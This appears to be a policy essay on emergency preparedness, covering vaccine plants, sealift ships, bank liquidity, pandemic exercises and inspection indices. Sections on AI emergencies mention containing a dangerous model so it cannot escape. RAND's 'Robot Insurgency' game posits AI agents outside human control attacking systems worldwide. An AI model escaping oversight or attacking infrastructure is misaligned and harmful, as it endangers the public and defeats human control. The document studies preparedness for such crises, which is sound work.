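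Emergent started commercial production of AstraZeneca's vaccine in July, before it had fixed all the faults. Most of the temporary workers it hired had little or no pharmaceutical experience, and poor cleaning let microbes spread. Early in 2021 it contaminated batches of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine while making both vaccines at the plant. Emergent later told the FDA that the sudden increase in production had strained the plant, which was operating at full capacity for the first time.

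The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) counted 525 million wasted coronavirus vaccine doses by August 2022, including about 60 million that expired in quarantine. The FDA did release more than 180 million doses made before it halted production in April 2021. The government had paid Emergent $330 million when it ended the company's contract in November 2021, according to the subcommittee's full report, *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

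Democratic staff wrote these reports about a contract that a Republican administration had signed, but the most damaging evidence in them comes from inspectors, customers and Emergent's own emails. Officials in a hurry may have had few better plants to choose from in May 2020, but they would have been in a stronger position if the government had paid Bayview to make occasional full-size batches over the previous eight years.

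### The US sealift fleet

The United States keeps a reserve of cargo ships to carry Army and Marine Corps equipment at the start of a war, before it can hire enough commercial vessels. Crews have to get each ship ready within five or ten days. The fleet costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to maintain.

In September 2019, US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, ordered 33 of the 61 ships to sea at short notice, in the largest test of its kind. The command put the fleet's success rate at about 41%, counting ships that were already out of service. Many of the ships were more than 40 years old, and some had steam engines that few civilian sailors still knew how to run.

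The Navy's Military Sealift Command misreported the condition of 15 ships in 2017 and 2018 because it relied on the ships' contractors to report it, according to Defense Daily's *IG Finds MSC Did Not Accurately Report Surge Sealift Vessel Readiness*. Commanders had been relying on figures that overstated the ships' condition. The Department of Defense Inspector General's audit, which the article covers, warned that the failure of one ship could delay the equipment of a whole armoured brigade.

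Even an accurate report of how many ships can sail would not show how fast an army could move. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* found that readiness tests do not accurately reflect what a ship and its crew would have to do on a real mission. It also found that ships are required to arrive earlier than the rest of the delivery system can support. If railways need ten days to bring tanks to the port, a ship that is ready in five will have to wait for them, and the money spent on making it ready sooner would be better spent on the railway.

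Maintenance alone cannot keep an old fleet in service. In 2018 the Navy planned to extend the lives of 31 ships, buy an estimated 26 used ones and start building replacements. By February 2025 it and its partner agencies had extended the lives of six, bought seven and built none, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). Extending a ship's life was growing more expensive and did not usually make the ship more reliable. Congress had capped purchases of foreign-built ships at ten, and officials said there was no American market for used ships of the right type. The Navy had dropped its design for new ships in 2019 because of the cost.

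The Inspector General recommended that the Navy review this strategy every year and set targets it could meet. The Navy disagreed, although the head of Transportation Command had told senators in 2022 that about 70% of the government's ships would be nearing the end of their service lives by 2032.

### Silicon Valley Bank's access to emergency loans

Banks in the United States can borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends against collateral such as government bonds. *Federal Reserve's Discount Window*, by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the Fed can lend quickly if a bank has signed up and pledged collateral in advance. A bank can test the arrangement by taking a small loan. At an interest rate of 5%, borrowing $1 million overnight costs about $140, plus staff time.

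Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $212 billion in assets, did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window in 2022. The Federal Reserve later found that the bank also lacked suitable arrangements for collateral. After the run on 9 March 2023, managers expected to lose over $100 billion more in deposits the next day. The bank tried to borrow but could not get enough in time, and regulators closed it on 10 March.

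Preparing properly would have cost more than $140. Many banks also borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and a bank cannot pledge the same bond to two lenders at once. The Home Loan Banks' regulator has since called for agreements that would let banks move collateral to the Fed quickly.

Embarrassment also discourages banks from using the discount window. William Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, said that if you borrow for anything other than a test, you have in effect "told the world you failed", according to the Richmond Fed. Bankers who hope never to use a facility have little reason to learn how it works. But Demchak's exception for tests suggests that they could practise without harming their banks' reputations.

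The Federal Reserve thought that readiness probably would not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. *Lender of Last Resort* (2025) argues instead that the bank was solvent and had plenty of collateral, and that regulators' decisions, as well as operational problems, prevented a sufficient loan. Part of the disagreement is about how to value long-term bonds, whose market price had fallen as interest rates rose. If the bank could have held them until they were repaid, its position was much better than their market price suggested. Either way, the collateral needed to be in place before the run began.

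A Reuters analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail (2023) found that other US banks were also unprepared to borrow from the Fed, and that the problem was worst among the smallest. Huther and Gohel (2025) report in *Learning from banks' 2023 borrowing from the Fed* that use of the discount window still reached a record after the bank failures of March 2023, but they conclude that severe stress was limited to a handful of banks.

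### Europe's reserved vaccine lines

The European Union drew on the pandemic when it designed EU FAB, a network of vaccine manufacturers that it pays to keep production lines available. In June 2023 its health agency HaDEA (2023) announced a contract with four suppliers in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. Together they would provide up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency, using three types of vaccine technology. According to a Reuters report on Zawya, the suppliers include Pfizer, and all of them must keep their plants up to date, monitor their supply chains and stockpile materials where necessary.

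HaDEA's *EU FAB* (2023) describes the contract's two phases. In the first, the EU pays to reserve capacity. The second begins if officials declare an emergency and decide to activate the network, and the suppliers then start making vaccine.

The price is less clear. When the EU invited bids, HaDEA (2022) gave a yearly budget of €160 million, but the European Commission (2022) described the same sum in a factsheet as the overall budget. The EU pays about €0.49 a year for each dose of annual capacity if the sum is yearly, and a fraction of that if it covers several years. Both estimates use the tender budget, and the suppliers may have agreed to less.

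Even the higher price, €160 million a year, is easy to defend if the production lines work. With a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic, the spending breaks even if it averts about €5.3 billion of losses per pandemic. The EU's output is roughly €17 trillion a year, so a pandemic that reduced it by 5% would cost about €2.3 billion a day, and reserved production would pay for itself if it ended that loss two or three days sooner. With a 0.3% chance, it would have to end the loss about 23 days sooner, which is still plausible for a vaccine that would otherwise have to wait for factory space.

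The European Commission does not appear to have activated the EU FAB network so far. Around the start of 2025, it was planning training on EU FAB and on how to write reservation contracts. EU FAB has one clear advantage over Bayview in that its tender was open only to companies that already had manufacturing sites in Europe with enough capacity. But a production line that makes one vaccine well may be hard to switch to another, and a reservation fee gives a supplier little reason to test whether it can make the switch. The EU could withhold part of the fee until each supplier has made a full-size batch of an unfamiliar vaccine.

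### Choosing between stockpiles, reserved production and daily use

An institution can store what it will need, pay a supplier to be ready to make it, or rely on people and equipment that already do similar work every day. Most emergencies call for a mixture of the three.

| Form | Most useful for | Usual failure | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | The first weeks, when nobody can buy more | Items expire or break, or staff have forgotten how to use them | Using and replacing items before they expire; switching machines on |
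| Reserved production | Later months, and products nobody can make in advance | Production starts late, or the supplier cannot deliver what it promised | Paying for test batches as well as space |
| Capacity in daily use | Skills and equipment with an ordinary purpose | It is already busy when the emergency comes | Some slack, and a contractual right to go first |

A stockpile has to last until new supplies arrive. California's guideline is a 90-day supply, or about 75 million masks. If a manufacturer could reliably start deliveries after 45 days, half as many would be enough. But if that manufacturer failed as Bayview did, hospitals would run out of masks halfway through the 90 days.

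Selling or using old stock before it expires avoids much of the waste. A bill analysis for the California Legislature estimated that such a system for protective equipment would cost about $1.2 million to set up, then $650,000 a year. The largest stock this system can keep fresh is yearly use multiplied by shelf life. If hospitals use 10 million masks a year and a mask lasts five years, they can use up a stock of 50 million before it expires, but any masks beyond that will go to waste.

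Discarding expired stock can be reasonable, as long as planners revise the plan to stop counting on it. The Lund Report found that Washington state discarded more than 14 million gowns and 5 million surgical masks that had cost it about $1.5 million. An official said that they had no market value and cost money to store.

California now requires hospitals to keep their own three-month supply of protective equipment. Staff use the equipment every day, so they will notice if it is faulty. But a hospital under financial pressure may let its reserve shrink, so someone has to check how much it holds.

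Capacity in daily use can also be unavailable in a widespread emergency, because everyone needs it at once. California hospitals often hire extra staff from the Midwest, but in late 2020 those workers were busy with outbreaks at home, according to Capital & Main. The arrangement works much better for an earthquake, which affects one region, than for a pandemic.

### Standby capacity for an AI emergency

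Responding to an AI emergency would require expert staff, secure computers, contacts at data centres and a way to run essential services without the affected systems. Governments could buy or arrange all of these in advance, but each would deteriorate differently.

A list of willing experts is the easiest kind of standby capacity to compile and to overestimate. In March 2020 Newsom asked medical workers to join a California Health Corps. Some 93,000 people responded, but Capital & Main reported that only about 900 were available and qualified. The state later spent $612 million on contract medical staff, according to CBS News. A list of AI experts could shrink in the same way, because many work for the developers that a government would be investigating and others lack security clearance. The list would also go out of date. If 20% of the 40 officials named in the illustrative UK plan changed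 jobs each year, about 26 would be left after two years. Paying a smaller group for several days' work a year would cost more per person but would show who turns up.

Officials also need computers where they can test a dangerous model without letting it escape or be stolen. If a government buys these computers, they may be too old for the newest models within a few years. If it reserves space with a cloud company, it depends on a supplier that may be caught up in the same emergency. Using a government-owned system every week for routine model testing would reveal faults early and keep its operators in practice, but officials would need to be able to interrupt that work in an emergency.

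Contacts at data centres most resemble Silicon Valley Bank's access to the Fed, because they cost very little to maintain but are almost impossible to arrange in an afternoon. The person who answers the phone must be able to confirm that the caller is from the government and find the machines running the suspect model, and must have permission to turn them off. An unannounced call at night would test all of this with little disruption, and regular exercises could test the other preparations.

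Offline fallback means keeping services such as hospitals, electricity and payments running by other means, such as paper records and manual controls. It weakens when experienced staff retire or suppliers remove the manual controls, and it becomes harder to maintain as more of the work moves to AI. Running a ward on paper for a few hours each year would expose many of the gaps.

The fallback is also useful against ordinary cyberattacks, which makes it easier to pay for. Suppose it costs £20 million a year across a country's hospitals. It would avert £150 million of losses in a major cyberattack and £1 billion in an AI emergency, and the chances of these happening in any year are 10% and 1%. The expected savings are £15 million and £10 million a year, so neither event alone justifies the cost, but together they do. A minister who thought the AI emergency half as likely would still expect the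 fallback to break even.

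## Testing the plan by exercise and inspection

To find out whether a dormant plan is usable, an institution can rehearse it or let someone else inspect it. Rehearsals range from a two-hour conversation to an order for ships to leave port, and each kind misses faults that another would reveal.

### What each kind of test can find

A tabletop exercise costs little because the participants only talk. It is good at showing that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, or that nobody has the legal power to do what the plan requires. It cannot test equipment such as ventilators, because the participants simply assume that it works.

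A tabletop exercise can show that staff know whom to warn, but a full-scale exercise, in which people actually do the work, can also show whether the warning arrives. For three days in August 2018, Vietnam's health ministry used trained actors to simulate an outbreak that began with one case of severe pneumonia. Staff at every level, from the local community to the national government, had to pass on the warning and respond once a laboratory confirmed MERS. *Testing early warning and response systems through a full-scale exercise in Vietnam* found that detection and reporting worked well.

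Testing organisations together matters because small failure rates compound. Suppose a response depends on five organisations in turn, and each does its part correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole response works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), although each organisation would usually pass a test of its own.

People who know the date of an exercise prepare for it, so an announced exercise shows how well a plan works when people are ready for it. A no-notice exercise measures ordinary readiness, as when US Transportation Command ordered 33 reserve cargo ships to sea in 2019. Outside inspectors check records, contracts and storerooms, and can find faults before the plan is needed, as FDA inspectors did at Emergent's Baltimore plant.

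| Test | Faults it can reveal | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Unclear authority, missing legal powers, conflicting assumptions | Broken equipment, slow deliveries, absent staff |
| Full-scale exercise | Messages that go astray, tasks that take longer than planned | Poor readiness on an ordinary day |
| No-notice test | Wrong phone numbers, neglected equipment, unfilled posts | Problems that appear only after days or weeks |
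| Outside inspection | Expired stock, staff counted in two plans, old lessons that nobody acted on | Bad decisions under pressure |

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus tested the UK's readiness for pandemic influenza over three days in October 2016. It was a command post exercise, which falls between a tabletop and a full-scale exercise. Participants work at their usual desks and hold real meetings but don't move patients or supplies. More than 950 people took part, from the UK and devolved governments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services.

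The scenario in Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) was an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise started in the seventh week of the response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have it.

The organisers judged the command structures sound, but concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. No document gave an overview of the response, and the national strategy referred to some plans and organisations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support them. Several areas would also have needed the same specialists at once.

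The exercise had limits. Some organisations had written their plans only months earlier and had not trained staff to use them. The exercise included no rolling news coverage, and participants discussed mass burials and rationing treatment without considering how the public might react.

The government's follow-up to the exercise was weak. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), nobody mentioned the exercise's main conclusion when a ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. Ministers did agree to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and taking more radical measures to control transmission, but a new board of officials then left all three out of its work plan. That August, Katharine Hammond warned the national security adviser that pressure on the health department's resources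 was the main risk to the work. Some of the work later stopped when officials turned to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

A Welsh Government table, written during the Covid-19 response and released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), marks about half of the exercise's 22 lessons as complete. "Complete" often meant that officials had produced a document. For example, the table marks the lesson on surge arrangements as complete because officials had issued guidance for Wales and drafted more for extreme cases. Plans to expand social care were on hold.

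One useful piece of follow-up was a pandemic influenza bill that officials drafted. It became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although they had to add powers to it.

Many people who would have to carry out the response never saw the findings. Peters reports in *Lloyd* that Mark Lloyd, who ran the Local Government Association, told the Inquiry the lessons had been kept secret from local government. The government did not publish the exercise report until October 2020.

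Acting on every lesson from the exercise would probably have helped care homes and hospitals in 2020, but it would not have given the UK mass testing and tracing. The exercise started in week seven of an epidemic that the UK had already failed to stop, so it tested how well the country could cope, and nobody had to find the first cases or decide whether to contain them.

In February 2016 English health officials had held an exercise much closer to the real problem, Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS. They discussed South Korea's 2015 outbreak, in which about 17,000 people went into quarantine, and agreed on 12 actions. These included a plan to increase testing capacity, a paper on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department was supposed to put someone in charge of each action, but never did so for any of them. It never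 completed the paper on South Korea's response or the planning for quarantine.

There had been earlier warnings. The Inquiry lists 13 important exercises between 2003 and 2018, five of which concerned coronaviruses. The earliest, in June 2003, drew attention to contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. The UK had run exercises on the right kind of virus but lacked a way to make departments act on what they learned.

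### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, travellers caught a new influenza virus in China and carried it abroad, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The virus made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The main exercise lasted four days in August and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, along with local health departments, tribal nations and businesses.

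The department's report found that HHS lacked clear authority and enough money to lead the federal response. Participants were unsure how the department's role differed from that of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which normally coordinates disaster relief. States had trouble requesting supplies, and American factories could not produce enough protective equipment, needles and syringes.

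HHS finished the report in January 2020, the same month the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case. It was too late to build factories, but the confusion about who was in charge should have been quicker to resolve. In mid-March, President Donald Trump moved leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA, while states were competing for masks and ventilators. The exercise had predicted these problems well. In May 2021, the U.S. death toll passed the 586,000 deaths in the exercise's scenario.

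It is harder to say how much better the country would have done if officials had acted at once. A clear division of roles might have saved weeks in obtaining supplies. But the exercise, like Cygnus, was about influenza, and it did little to prepare officials for the early failures in Covid-19 testing. It also could not show whether political leaders would follow their health agencies' advice.

### South Korea's exercise on an unknown pneumonia

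On 17 December 2019, two dozen infectious disease specialists met at the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) for a tabletop exercise. In their scenario, a South Korean family developed pneumonia after visiting China, where doctors had reported cases of an unidentified disease. The disease then spread to the family's colleagues and to medical staff.

The organisers had chosen a new coronavirus for the exercise because of the 2015 MERS outbreak. The specialists worked out a series of tests to identify the pathogen and find its origin. Laboratories would first rule out known causes of the symptoms, then read the genetic sequence of whatever remained. The KCDC had set up a laboratory task force in 2018 to diagnose outbreaks of unknown cause, so the specialists had a method to build on.

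A participant said the exercise led directly to tools South Korea used less than a month later (The Japan Times, 2020). The country began using the specialists' measures when the first suspected patient appeared (RNZ, 2020). By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths from Covid-19, compared with more than 70,000 in the UK, whose population is about 30% larger.

The exercise probably saved some time in the laboratory, but it can explain very little of that difference. After MERS, South Korea had built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It had also given officials stronger powers to trace contacts and approve new tests in an emergency. Developing the test for Covid-19 still depended on the virus's genetic sequence, which Chinese scientists published in January 2020. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, the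 country approved its first test on 7 February, and many experts thought the preparations since MERS had been inadequate. The government had not built specialised infectious disease hospitals, for example.

The claim that the exercise led directly to these tools also comes from a participant. But the exercise had an advantage over Cygnus because the people who found the gap ran the laboratories and could fill it themselves within weeks. Most of the Cygnus lessons needed money and agreement from several departments.

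### Exercise Pegasus

In autumn 2025 the UK held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise to date. The scenario, described in a ministerial statement to Parliament, was an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Thousands of people took part on three main days, which covered the emergence of the virus, attempts to contain it and attempts to limit the damage. The exercise corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus, because the virus was not influenza and participants had to deal with the outbreak from the beginning.

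The UK health department's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published in March 2026, includes early findings that decision-making roles and guidance needed to be clearer, particularly for local organisations, and that departments needed to agree which frontline workers would receive protective equipment first. The health department had tested its response plan in draft so that participants could find faults before it was final.

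The finding about roles resembles the first lesson from Cygnus, that the UK needed a single document describing who does what in a pandemic. Officials stopped working on one so they could prepare for a no-deal Brexit, and the Cabinet Office developed the document only in 2025, nine years after the exercise. The Cabinet Office now has to revise it in light of Pegasus.

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published its full report on the exercise. It is not yet late by its own timetable, because a government whip told the House of Lords in January that the report would come out this winter, after a fourth phase on recovery planned for the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported that the Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended that governments set out their findings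 within three months of an exercise and then publish an action plan. Under that recommendation, the full findings were due by about February 2026, three months after the three main days ended.

Waiting for the recovery phase makes the report more complete, but local organisations need to know now which of their arrangements failed. The government could have published a full account of the first three phases and added recovery later. The Inquiry wants a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, so a report that takes more than a year leaves much less time to fix problems before the next one.

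### Whether exercises improve performance

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of these exercises and found that they generally improved participants' knowledge and confidence and helped organisations find gaps in their plans. There was much less evidence about whether organisations fixed those gaps or performed better in a real emergency.

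Many studies rely on what participants say about themselves. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* describes an exercise that public health teams in Toronto ran in October 2022 for staff from care homes and other shared housing. Staff answered 12 questions before and after the exercise about how much they knew and how prepared they felt. Higher scores would mean that staff felt readier, but not necessarily that they would stop an outbreak sooner.

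Real emergencies provide better evidence, but they are rare. In a later study, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health workers who had treated victims of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared, but they may have been more experienced to begin with.

The bombing also showed that faults found in an exercise can recur in a real attack if nobody corrects them. A counter-terrorism exercise in Manchester in May 2016 had shown that the police officer in charge of the control room could become overwhelmed, and that the police could fail to tell other services what kind of attack it was. Both happened on the night of the bombing, a year later. The public inquiry criticised the police for not acting on the lesson.

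A stronger study would randomly assign some hospitals in a group to run an exercise, then give every hospital in the group the same no-notice test several months later. This would separate the effect of the exercise from existing differences between the hospitals. It could also show how quickly the benefit fades, which governments need to know to decide how often to repeat an exercise.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

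No government has had to respond to the most serious AI emergencies, so much of the evidence on how officials might behave comes from exercises. AI companies hold some exercises in private, but RAND publishes findings from its "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Each game lasts two hours. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The participants receive intelligence about a crisis, discuss options prepared by fictional staff and recommend what the president should do. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year. That is roughly 13 players per game.

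RAND has published reports on several scenarios. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players first learn of a Chinese AI programme, then hear from an American company that wants government help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide cyberattack, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineered pandemic.

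| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What participants found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; a US company then says it has done so | A way to check technical claims and judge how long a lead would last; a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents outside human control attack computer systems around the world | Rapid identification of the attacker; resilient infrastructure; a detailed plan made in advance |
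| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident, and states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons | Early warning of outbreaks; monitoring of who is acquiring the technology; better intelligence |

In two of the three scenarios, the main difficulty was establishing what had happened. Players in Robot Insurgency chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. In Two Moonshots, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of that lead and seek an understanding with China. A government that cannot quickly check a company's claim would have to choose between these responses with little evidence.

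The illustrative UK plan for automated AI research depends on a similar judgement by the AI Security Institute, so officials should rehearse it using a scenario in which test results are incomplete and the developer is uncooperative.

RAND says the games are meant to help people prepare for crises rather than predict them, and the games cannot show how likely any of these crises is. The designers also influence the conclusions by deciding how the AI behaves and what information players receive. For example, players who have just spent two hours on a scenario about an engineered virus will naturally ask for better disease surveillance. Several groups of experienced people disagreed about what to do when given the same facts, which is more informative than such requests.

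The games also do not test whether real agencies could carry out the players' recommendations. If a player orders a data centre to shut down, no one has to find the right telephone number, prove their authority or wait for a lawyer. A two-hour game is too short to show how officials would decide when they are tired in the second week of a crisis, and players may choose more boldly than they would in office because they risk nothing.

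Even so, the games are a cheap way to decide what to test next. If players keep asking for a way to verify companies' claims, the government could give its own testers an unfamiliar model and a deadline. If players ask for a response plan for a cyberattack by AI agents, officials could write one and rehearse it with the people who run hospitals and power stations.

### Whether inspection scores predict outcomes

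Outside inspection can also be a poor guide to how well a country will handle a real emergency. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, published the Global Health Security Index. Working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, they had used public information to score 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the UK second with 77.9. Both later had very high death tolls from Covid-19.

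*Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken, Chin and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores had reported more cases and deaths. A larger study in The Lancet (2022) covered 177 countries and found no meaningful link between scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more closely linked to infection rates.

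The index's defenders replied that reported deaths are misleading. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations, who were more likely to die of Covid-19, and they count deaths more completely. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) therefore compared each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, with the number expected for a population of its age:

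mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected for the country's age structure

The invented figures below show how much this can matter.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | Older country, high score | Younger country, low score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 200 | 30 |
| Estimated excess | 200 | 120 |
| Expected for its age structure | 250 | 80 |
| Mortality ratio | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The older country did nearly seven times worse on reported deaths but better on the mortality ratio. In the real data, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality ratios, though the United States did worse than expected from its score.

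Several members of that team had helped produce the index, so they had an interest in defending it. Their adjustment is sensible, but it does not fully settle the dispute, because the Lancet study also adjusted death rates for age. The two studies measured different outcomes, and high-scoring countries differ from others in many ways besides preparedness.

The index seems most useful as a list of a country's capabilities. It can record that a laboratory network exists, but it is much worse at predicting whether leaders will use it promptly. It therefore measures part of what makes a plan usable and very little of what makes it credible. A high average score can also hide the absence of a capability that the whole response depends on.

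### Inspecting the UK's capabilities

The UK government inspects its own preparations through the National Capabilities Assessment, which compares departments' capabilities with the demands of the reasonable worst cases. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office says that, for the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science red-teamed the results by deliberately looking for flaws.

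Suppose a department reports that it could evacuate 2,000 hospital patients in a day with 300 ambulances. A red team would ask whether those ambulances are already busy, whether another department's plan counts the same vehicles, and when anyone last moved even 50 patients. If the team concluded that only 100 ambulances would be free, the department would have to change the plan or find more ambulances. Cygnus had revealed a similar problem with specialists whom several areas would need at once.

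The Cabinet Office has acknowledged "systemic findings" and says that departments are addressing them, but the assessment is internal, so the public cannot tell which capabilities failed. Some secrecy is justified because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but the government could still publish how many capabilities failed and how many it has since fixed.

More seriously, the assessment misses anything the reasonable worst-case scenarios leave out. In 2016, a red team could have confirmed every detail of the UK's influenza preparations without asking how the country would test for a new coronavirus. Red teams therefore need permission to question the scenarios as well as the plans for responding to them.

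The government also plans to have panels of independent experts examine its preparations for the crises with the widest effects and recommend improvements. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot with the UK Resilience Academy in December 2025, but had not launched the full programme by July 2026. The panels could be more candid than officials who must keep working with the departments they assess, as long as the panels can see the classified plans and return later to check what has changed.

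Separate assessments of local preparations since 2024 have covered subjects such as flooding, cyberattacks and excess deaths, and have helped departments find gaps between national and local plans. Local resilience forums have also begun to review one another. Reviewers from another area will know which arrangements tend to fail in practice, though they may go easy on colleagues who will soon review them.

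### Results that should count as failure

Organisers who wait until after a test to decide what counts as failure can describe almost any result as a useful lesson. They should agree the criteria beforehand, and the plan's owner should treat it as unusable until someone has fixed the fault and repeated the relevant part of the test. Any of the following should count:

- Two organisations claim the same decision, or each waits for the other to make it.
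- A person, supplier or foreign contact named in the plan cannot be reached, or cannot do the job in the time allowed.
- The response depends on staff, stocks or legal powers that do not exist, or that another plan needs at the same time.
- Participants succeed only because the organisers gave them information that no real agency could have obtained.
- A serious fault from an earlier exercise or inspection appears again.
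- Three months after the test, a serious finding still has no owner, deadline or budget.

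## Making others believe the plan, and making sure it is followed

A plan that passes every test can still fail if its owner decides not to follow it, or if the people it is meant to reassure haven't heard of it or don't believe it. For example, a central bank's promise to lend during a panic will calm depositors only if they know about it and expect the bank to keep it. Publishing the plan may help, but for some events publication is dangerous.

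### When publishing a plan can cause the event

A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so it can fail simply because its customers expect each other to withdraw their money. News that officials are preparing for a bank's failure gives its customers a reason to expect it.

Suppose a Greek saver in 2012 has €10,000 in the bank. Hiding the money at home would cost the equivalent of €50 in trouble and risk of theft. If Greece left the euro, the deposit would be converted into a new currency and lose half its value, or €5,000. Withdrawing the money therefore makes sense if the chance of an exit is above 1% (€50 ÷ €5,000). A saver who put the chance at 0.5% would leave the money in the bank, but would withdraw it if reading about an official exit plan raised that estimate to 2%. If enough savers did the same, the banks would run out of cash, which could force the exit that officials had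 considered unlikely.

A secret plan cannot reassure anyone, outsiders cannot correct its mistakes, and its owner can let it lapse without anyone noticing, as may have happened with the UK's missing SARS plan.

Whether publicising a plan helps depends largely on how the plan would affect the people whose behaviour could set off the event. Governments advertise deposit insurance because it removes depositors' reason to run on a bank. Publicising a plan to convert savings into a weaker currency would give them a reason to withdraw their money.

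### Planning for a Leave vote

Before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the Bank of England and the Treasury planned for the financial effects of a Leave vote, while the government barred other departments from formal planning. The Bank's preparations were public. In March, more than three months before the vote, Morris (2016) reported in *EU referendum* that the Bank was on standby to pump billions of pounds into the financial system.

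On the morning after the Brexit vote, the Bank of England's governor, Mark Carney, said that the Bank could provide more than £250 billion through its normal facilities and could also lend foreign currency, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Statement from the Governor of the Bank of England* (2016). The pound fell by about 8% against the dollar that day, but no large bank ran short of funds. Ministers credited the Bank's plan, though they had an interest in doing so. An offer of cash does make lenders less likely to panic, but the extra capital that banks had built up since 2008 probably helped too.

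In evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee (*Foreign Policy Developments July 2016*, 2016), Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond said that the decision not to plan elsewhere was "not an oversight". He said ministers had discussed it before the campaign and feared that a leaked assessment would look like an unwarranted intervention. He also saw no urgency, because leaving the EU would take years.

Officials could have started preparing before the June vote without committing anybody to a plan. Oliver Letwin, the minister who led the preparations after the vote, had a team that spent the summer identifying the trade negotiators the government lacked, collecting facts about tariffs and writing papers that set out options. All of this could have been started earlier. Letwin argued in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016) that nobody could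 have imposed a ready-made plan on a new prime minister, but David Cameron had said before the vote that he would stay in office whatever the result.

The fear of a leak was a better argument, though it justified keeping the plan small and neutral more than having no plan. British officials had planned intensively for withdrawal before the 1975 referendum. *Officials were ready for Brexit in the past* (Aqui, 2019) describes how they even drafted a statement to Parliament reaffirming membership of NATO, in case a vote to leave shook confidence in Britain's other alliances. Patrick Nairne, one of the officials in charge, worried that any plan would seem biased towards staying. Officials therefore used the exit date proposed by ministers who opposed membership, while warning that it might be too early to secure acceptable terms.

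In 2016 some officials prepared for a Leave vote despite the ban. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017) reports that they held an away day, without Cameron's knowledge, to discuss what they would face on 24 June. Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, denied that this was contingency planning, saying "there was no plan". Officials could still think about a Leave vote under the ban, but it was much harder for them to assign tasks or recruit anyone.

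*UK Government 'negligent' for not preparing for Brexit, MPs say* (May, 2016) reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee called the decision not to instruct key departments "gross negligence" and concluded that it had worsened the uncertainty after the vote. The charge of negligence is well founded, because the vote had only two possible outcomes and the polls were close. The claim about uncertainty is harder to establish. Hammond replied that the uncertainty came from having to negotiate with 27 other countries, and Aqui considers it impossible to know whether a plan would have led to a better withdrawal.

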